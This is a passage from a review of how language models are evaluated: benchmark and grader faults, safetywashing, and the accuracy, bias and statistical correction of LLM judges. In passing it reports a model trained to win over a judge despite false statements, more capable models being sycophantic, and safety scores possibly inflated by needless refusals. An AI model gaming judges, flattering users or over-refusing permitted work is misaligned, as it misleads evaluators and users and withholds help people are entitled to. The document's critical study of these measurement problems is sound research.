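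*One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) includes a recovery test of this kind. Small restrictions on wording made the answers of seven instruction-tuned models 14% to 48% less comprehensive. A two-pass procedure that did not impose the restriction from the start recovered 59% to 96% of the loss, so the models evidently still had most of the missing content. LLM judges did most of the scoring, but people who didn't know which answers were written under the restriction confirmed that content had gone missing.

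Feuer and colleagues didn't report such a check for the DPO models, but the make-up of SOS-Bench limits how much of the loss formatting errors could explain. Only 1,800 of the 22,550 knowledge questions, those from LiveBench and the MATH test, are labelled "exact match". The rest are labelled "accuracy", which for multiple-choice tests often means comparing the probabilities of the options. The team's own UltraChat model got about 14% of the LiveBench knowledge questions right before DPO. Assuming it also got 10% of the MATH questions right, its knowledge score would have fallen by 0.9 points, half of the actual loss, if DPO had ruined its formatting so badly that it failed every exact-match question.

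That calculation assumes that larger tests get more weight and that format doesn't affect the "accuracy" tests. If all tests had equal weight, the exact-match tests would make up over half of the category, and a drop of about three points on them would explain the whole loss. A format problem could therefore be the cause, but only if it affected DPO models more than SFT models, since a problem common to both would mostly cancel out.

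### Faulty questions and faulty graders

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for bad questions in nine widely used benchmarks. They started from the Rasch model, in which the chance of a right answer depends only on the model's ability $\theta$ and the question's difficulty $z$:

$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(\theta - z)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a question in place of one of the competitors. If it holds, a model that does well on one question should tend to do well on every other, so a question that strong models miss and weak ones answer correctly is suspicious. Truong and colleagues ranked questions by how suspicious they were and had experts examine the top 50 in each benchmark. In the benchmark where the experts found the most faults, 84% of those 50 questions were faulty, though this is not the rate for the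 benchmark as a whole.

The faults included medical questions in MMLU that refer to a missing photograph or chart, and an answer key that wrongly stated that blood lactate falls during intense exercise. One safety question in AIR-Bench uses heavy slang to ask for a story based on a negative stereotype of a South Asian "bird", meaning a woman. Models that misunderstood the slang and wrote about actual birds got better safety scores, so the question rewarded a lack of understanding, as WMDP does.

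The grading was often the main problem. Truong and colleagues found that about 30 of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, the school mathematics test, were invalid under the HELM leaderboard's grading. One was ambiguous, one had a wrong answer key, and in the other 28 the grader mishandled correct answers. It accepted "$7" for a sum of money but rejected "$7.00", even though the question gave prices to the cent.

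In a before-and-after comparison, wrong answer keys mostly shrink real changes. If 5% of keys are wrong, a true loss of 1.8 points will show up as about 1.7. A grader that is too strict about formatting can show a change when the model's ability hasn't changed. For example, training that makes a model write "$7.00" instead of "$7" will lower its score without affecting its arithmetic. Overly strict grading is the more worrying fault here because preference tuning changes style.

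Both problems can be fixed, and an LLM can help. When Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 look for invalid GSM8K questions, 98% of those it flagged were invalid. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to find the chosen option in each reply, with pattern-matching software as a backup, and got a usable answer from 99.9% of about 102,000 replies. MixEval also uses a model to compare replies with stored answers. A model in this role doesn't decide which answer is better, so any bias toward a particular style is less likely to affect the scores, though researchers still need to check its accuracy.

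### Do the tests measure what their names promise?

A test has construct validity if its score reflects the quality it claims to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence of validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested, as is common for qualities such as harmlessness. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a special output format, which can itself be difficult for a model.

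The review is mainly a criticism of fixed scoring, since 81% of the benchmarks used exact matching at least in part and 17% used LLM judges. It doesn't show that LLM judges are more valid, and Bean and colleagues call one fixed-answer test, GSM8K, generally valid for school mathematics, despite some contamination (test questions leaking into training data). The 28 grading faults are compatible with this because they came from HELM's software, and the same questions can make a good test with a different grader.

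A further problem with safety tests is what Ren and colleagues call safetywashing, or presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. They gave chat models 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and used the main common factor in the results, which explained 71% of the variance, as a capability score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with the benchmarks scored so that higher means safer.

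| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Pleasing an LLM judge | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Finding the answer in the text | 0.77 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning human votes | 0.62 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safety training | −0.31 |
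| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not assuming a stereotype | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked model capability. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. The sycophancy result fits poorly with SOS-Bench's definition of honesty, because more capable models were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The results don't give much support to judge-based scoring either, because MT-Bench scores tracked capability as closely as TruthfulQA scores did. A high MT-Bench score is therefore no sign of a separate quality called alignment.

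The correlations come from models as far apart as the half-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 and Mixtral 8x22B, and they would probably be weaker among models of similar ability. Researchers can also avoid much of the problem by comparing versions of one base model, as Feuer and colleagues did. Ren and colleagues answer that norms for such comparisons have been weak in practice and that later work tends to drop them. In the DPO experiment, at least, general ability probably doesn't explain the main safety gain, because Magpie's safety score rose by 5.0 points while its knowledge score fell by 1.8.

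A newer study supports much of this. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that several kinds of safety test, including those for ethics and bias, correlated more with capability tests than with one another. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after. BBQ accuracy, which may supply 45% of the SOS-Bench safety score, correlated more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The text doesn't give the answer, so a model that picks John may be biased or may just reason badly.

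Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety tests are badly made, since two good tests of different parts of safety needn't agree. Refusal is the clearest case. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so testing just one kind of refusal would give a misleading picture. SOS-Bench includes two sets designed to catch needless refusals, but they have 550 questions between them. If tests are weighted by their number of questions, a model that failed all 550 would lose only 0.4 points of its safety score. Magpie's gain could therefore come partly from the model refusing too often.

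In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, two benchmarks also ranked models more similarly if both used an LLM judge or neither did, and this mattered more than whether they were supposed to test the same thing. A multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the judge-scored refusal tests. Some of the disagreement between judge-scored and fixed-answer benchmarks may therefore come from the question format and scoring method, even when both test the same quality.

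### What an answer key can't score

Fixed-answer benchmarks can measure accuracy, but not clarity or tact. If a patient asks what a biopsy result means, one answer may be full of jargon while another explains the result kindly and says what to ask the doctor. If both are equally accurate, both get full marks. Many other useful requests, such as planning a difficult conversation or improving a draft, have no single right answer. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks. They also note that multiple-choice tests are easy to score but can be gamed and seldom resemble real use.

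Feuer and colleagues accept part of this. They note that stored answers can fall short of an ideal ground truth on open-ended tasks such as summarizing, and they don't propose abandoning judges. One benchmark they recommend, FLASK, has an evaluator rate specific skills instead of giving one overall preference. Narrower questions clarify what the judge should reward, but they don't guarantee that it will distinguish those qualities. In Feuer and colleagues' later study, the ratings for most pairs of criteria ranked models almost identically, and Chehbouni and colleagues cite other research in which judges confused fluency with relevance.

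## When do judge scores follow correctness?

Judge scores follow correctness best when the judge could have answered the question itself or is given the right answer. On hard questions with known answers, the best judges of early 2026 pick the correct response about nine times in ten, and GPT-4o does so about six times in ten. Changing the judge's instructions or statistically adjusting scores for style helps less reliably. Researchers can use a small set of labelled answers to correct a judge's average error, but not its individual verdicts.

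### Picking the correct answer

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues built *JudgeBench* to test whether judges recognize a correct answer. They took questions with answer keys from MMLU-Pro (knowledge), LiveBench (reasoning and mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming). GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the team kept only questions that it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each of the benchmark's 350 pairs has one right and one wrong answer by the same model, so differences in style give the judge little help. The team also dropped answers that the automatic grader had rejected only for their format.

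The judge sees each pair in both orders. It earns the point if it picks the right answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as chance, which fits a judge that guesses once and keeps the same answer when the order is swapped. A judge that picked an answer at random each time would score only 25%, so GPT-4o's 56.6% reflects more skill than a comparison with 50% suggests. With the same Arena-Hard instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest setting, scored 80.9%.

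A model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy at solving the same questions. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The two rates differed more within individual subjects. Judging was easier than solving in mathematics but harder in programming, where Claude solved 88% of the problems and judged 64% of the pairs correctly.

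In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes ran the pairs again in March and April 2026, as part of a study of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. They compared the results with MT-Bench, where the labels are the preferences of expert raters. Besides accuracy they report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that two raters with the same habits would reach by luck.

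| Judge | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench kappa | MT-Bench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79.1% | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 0.28 | 0.47 |

These accuracies are not comparable with the original ones, because each judge saw each pair only once. The change of method alone raised GPT-4o's accuracy by ten points. The accuracies also look slightly too high. If the two labels are equally common, an accuracy of 96.4% should give a kappa of about 0.93, but the reported kappa is 0.84, and Claude Opus 4.6 has the lower accuracy but the higher kappa. Accuracy probably leaves out some ties or missing verdicts that kappa counts as errors. However, the team switched off built-in reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4 and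 Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have lowered their scores.

The last two columns show that a judge's agreement with human preference is a poor guide to whether it can find the right answer. Across all 21 judges, the two kappas have a Pearson correlation of 0.66, but most of that comes from the extremes. The 13 judges in the middle of the MT-Bench ranking look about equally good there, with kappas within 0.04 of one another, but their JudgeBench kappas range from 0.28 to 0.72. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, kappa nearly doubled on JudgeBench but barely changed on MT-Bench.

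The wrong answers in JudgeBench are GPT-4o's mistakes from 2024, and a much stronger model can probably solve most of the questions, which limits what the high scores of 2026 show. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. A judge that catches 95% of GPT-4o's errors may do much worse on errors made by models of its own generation, which are the ones that matter when a developer evaluates a new model.

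### Stronger judges, reference answers and rubrics

The simplest remedy is a stronger judge. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses judges to find the best instruction for a task without labelled answers. A judge compares two instructions' responses to the same question and picks the better one. The team counted how often the judge chose the correct answer when the two answers differed.

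| Judge | Geometric shapes | Tracking seven objects | Web of lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 89% | 85% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87% | 98% | 99% |

All three tasks come from BIG-Bench Hard. The judge's errors affected which instruction the search chose. In a separate test with 20 instructions for the geometry task, the search found the best one within four rounds when the judge was perfect. With Llama as the judge, it stayed at an instruction ranked between sixth and eighth. On the object-tracking task, where Llama is usually right, the same search reached the second-best instruction. With Claude as the judge, the search found better instructions for the geometry task than it did with Llama.

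A stronger judge is not always available, since the newest models may be better than any judge. Giving the judge a correct reference answer avoids this problem, because the judge then has to compare two texts instead of working out the answer itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) argues for using human reference answers in this way. For that paper, Krumdick and colleagues collected correctness labels on models' answers to questions such as how the cost, equity and consolidation methods of accounting differ. Zheng and colleagues had already found that a reference answer reduced judges' failures in mathematics and reasoning.

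Newer models can judge correctness accurately when they are given the verified answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Ten reasoning models then compared each response with the verified answer and marked it right or wrong, under six combinations of instructions and reasoning effort. On average, their marks were correct 96.5% of the time, and reducing the reasoning effort did not lower accuracy.

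That figure is somewhat generous, because the judges helped set the labels. Where at least 90% of the 60 set-ups agreed, the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct, and they resolved only the other 47 items by hand. All 60 set-ups agreed on 429 of the 600 items, so none could be marked wrong on those. An average error rate of 3.5% is 21 errors, all among the remaining 171 items, so the judges were wrong on about 12% of the items on which there was any disagreement. The share of errors that came from accepting a wrong answer also varied by up to 56 percentage points between judge models, so two equally accurate judges could still give a model different scores.

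A judge that has a reference answer for every question does the same job as MixEval's grader. This measures correctness well, but someone has to supply the answers, and judges were meant to remove that need.

Rubrics are a compromise for tasks with no single right answer. *GreekBarBench* (2025) tests models on legal questions that require free-text answers citing statutes and the facts of the case. It compares several judges with human experts and finds that rubrics designed for the benchmark, which tie marks to specific passages of text, improved the judges' agreement with the experts.

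Judges can also write their own rubrics, but the evidence for this is about consistency rather than correctness. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Self-written rubrics reduced inconsistency between the two orders of a pair by 16.1%, and contradictions across a set of six answers by 11.0%. But a consistent judge can still be wrong. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts when rerun, yet it had the strongest bias toward one position and one of the lowest kappas on JudgeBench.

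### Style control

Style control works by adding a term for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\bigl(s_a - s_b + \beta(x_a - x_b)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ measures a feature of the answer, such as its length or number of headings, and $\beta$ is the estimated effect of that feature on the judge's preference. The leaderboard then ranks models by strength $s$ alone.

$\beta$ is hard to estimate. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that comparisons between items can't separate quality from bias. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and always writes one unit more than B. The data fit perfectly whether A is better by 0.41 and length has no effect, or the two are equally good and the judge adds 0.41 for each unit of length. More comparisons only make the estimate of 60% more precise. In 48 real sets of judgments, every value of $\beta$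 explained the data equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. The "corrected" score therefore depends on what the analyst assumed beforehand.

Arena-Hard has more information to base its adjustment on, since the length of a model's answers varies from prompt to prompt. But a model may write more on a prompt because it has more useful things to say, and then the adjustment removes credit for real quality along with the bias. Xu and colleagues propose either using a few items of known quality as anchors or presenting the same content in two styles, so that any difference between the two verdicts must come from style.

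Among 15 judges, correction helped five cheap ones that were competent but biased, and it did not help the frontier models. For those five, it raised the share of the truly best items that reached the top of the ranking by 20 to 32 percentage points.

Researchers disagree about how much bias remains in newer judges. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in answer length with the verdict on MT-Bench and found almost no bias toward length. Correlations so close to zero are surprising, because this measure would also pick up a justified preference for fuller answers, and the team warns against assuming that the bias has gone. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that bias is still common in strong judges. On its measure of susceptibility to length, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 66.0, o4-mini 30.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11.2. Its benchmark alters answers to bring out each bias, which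 may be why it found more bias than Norman and colleagues, who studied existing answers.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that debiasing a judge may also hide real improvements by turning moderate differences in quality into ties. And no adjustment for style helps a judge detect false statements. When Liu and colleagues applied style control to the small Llama model they had trained against a judge, it still scored level with o3.

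### Asking for accuracy first

If judges give too much weight to style, the simplest remedy would be to instruct them to put accuracy first. Yorke tried this on Arena-Hard, using GPT-4.1 to compare fixed answers by GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 programming and mathematics prompts. The judge's new instructions were to require accurate claims, code, calculations and reasoning, and to prefer the more accurate answer even if the other was more helpful.

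Switching to the accuracy-first instructions changed the winner, or created or removed a tie, on 26.9% of the prompts. That is only a little above the 21.2% that changed when Yorke reran the original instructions, and rerunning the new ones changed 19.3%. The switch changed 6.7 percentage points more outcomes than the average of the two reruns. The total score moved by 0.49 points (interval −1.90 to +0.95), so the two models would have ranked the same.

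Yorke's study does not show which verdicts were right, so the extra changes could be corrections, new mistakes or a mixture. Marking the same answers against a key would show which they were. The new instructions also dropped the step in which the judge writes its own answer. That step may be valuable, since Zhou's judge accepted few wrong answers once it had to commit to its own. Because Yorke's experiment changed both things at once, a gain from stressing accuracy could have cancelled a loss from dropping the judge's own answer.

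Such instructions may help little, because a judge that can't tell which answer is right won't become reliable by giving correctness more weight. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare about 50,000 pairs of answers, overall and on 87 separate qualities. When two judges preferred different answers overall, they still agreed on 86% of the individual qualities. But they agreed only 66% of the time on which final answer was correct and 64% of the time on factual accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

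Changing how much each quality counts does help when the judge assesses the qualities well. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's 87 comparisons and used labelled examples to learn how much weight to give each one. Average agreement with the labels on unseen pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. They also compared this method with listing the six most important qualities in a rubric. The learned weights worked better for three of the four judges they tested and about equally well for the fourth. However, many of the labels are human or AI preferences, so the gain is partly in predicting those preferences.

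### When a good correlation hides bad choices

Developers often validate a judge by correlating its scores with trusted scores across many answers. The correlation can be high even if the judge is useless for choosing between answers to the same prompt. In this invented example, a judge scores two answers to each of three prompts.

| Prompt | True quality, answer 1 | True quality, answer 2 | Judge, answer 1 | Judge, answer 2 |
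|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Across the six answers, judge scores have a 0.92 correlation with correctness, yet the judge scores the worse answer higher on every prompt. The correlation is high because the scores track which prompts are easy, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

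Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this in real data. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. These figures imply that only about an eighth of the overall correlation comes from agreement about which answer to a prompt is better. The rest comes from agreement about which prompts have higher-scoring answers.

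Choosing whichever of the four answers the judge scored highest captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random choice. The judge found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. It used only about 20 of the possible scores, and it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score in 67% of comparisons.

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly recovered much of the lost information. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. However, 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which makes both results look better. Landesberg also found that the advantage did not always hold with four answers and a limited budget. The reference scores are stored ratings rather than an answer key, so the experiment tests choices between answers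 more than correctness.

In preference optimization, a judge or reward model often selects the best and worst of several answers to one prompt, as in the SimPO experiments. Only the correlation within prompts matters for that selection. Landesberg accepts that overall measures can still be appropriate for comparing models over many prompts, but this comparison may be too easy if the models differ widely in ability. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues tested judges on pairs of models close in ability, as a developer's successive versions usually are, and every judge's correlation with human judgments was low.

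### Correcting the average with a few labels

If people check a small sample of answers, they can estimate how often the judge errs and correct its total. Let $R$ be the true share of wrong answers, $t$ the share of wrong answers that the judge flags and $f$ the share of right answers that it flags by mistake. The judge then reports an error rate of

$$R_J = f + (t - f)R, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R = \frac{R_J - f}{t - f}$$

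*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to test whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also corrects scores with the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which are $t$ and $1-f$. In the invented figures below for two models, the judge is biased toward model B's style and so misses more of its errors.

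| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 20% | 30% |
| Wrong answers flagged ($t$) | 70% | 45% |
| Right answers flagged ($f$) | 5% | 5% |
| Error rate according to the judge | 18% | 17% |
| Corrected with A's rates | 20% | 18% |
| Corrected with the model's own rates | 20% | 30% |

The judge scores B slightly higher, and the correction reverses this only if people have checked a sample of B's answers. The judge's error rates measured on one model can mislead when applied to another model, or to the same model after training.

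The correction also adds uncertainty. Suppose the judge has marked 10,000 of A's answers and people have checked 200, of which 40 were wrong. The estimate of $t$ then rests on only those 40 answers, and the corrected error rate has a standard error of 3.1 points. Using the 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of 2.8 points. If the judge flagged 95% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, the corrected rate's standard error would drop to 1.3 points. Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which a judge is good enough for their test to beat direct checking.

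Another family of methods, prediction-powered inference, gives a more precise estimate when the judge is mediocre. It takes the share of answers the judge flags as wrong in the large set and adds the average difference between label and verdict in the small one. In the example, the judge flags 18% of the large set, and it flags 36 of the 200 checked answers when 40 are wrong, which adds 2 points. The estimate is again 20%, but with a standard error of 2.3 points. Feng and colleagues accept some loss of precision to see what kind of errors the judge makes. When the judge's error rates are uncertain, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses bounds on them and lets the rates differ between kinds of answer.

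*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit that applies to all these methods. When the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half.

An example shows where the half comes from. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. A judge that is also right 90% of the time makes 100 mistakes, as many as if it approved every answer. Its verdicts are most useful if it flags all 100 wrong answers and mistakenly flags 100 right ones. With unlimited verdicts, the share of labels saved is then at most the squared correlation between verdict and truth, which is 0.44 here. This figure approaches one half as the model's error rate falls toward zero, if the judge's error rate falls with it.

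A team that needed 1,000 expert labels to evaluate a new frontier model would therefore still need at least 500 with such a judge. The savings in Dorner and colleagues' experiments were even smaller.
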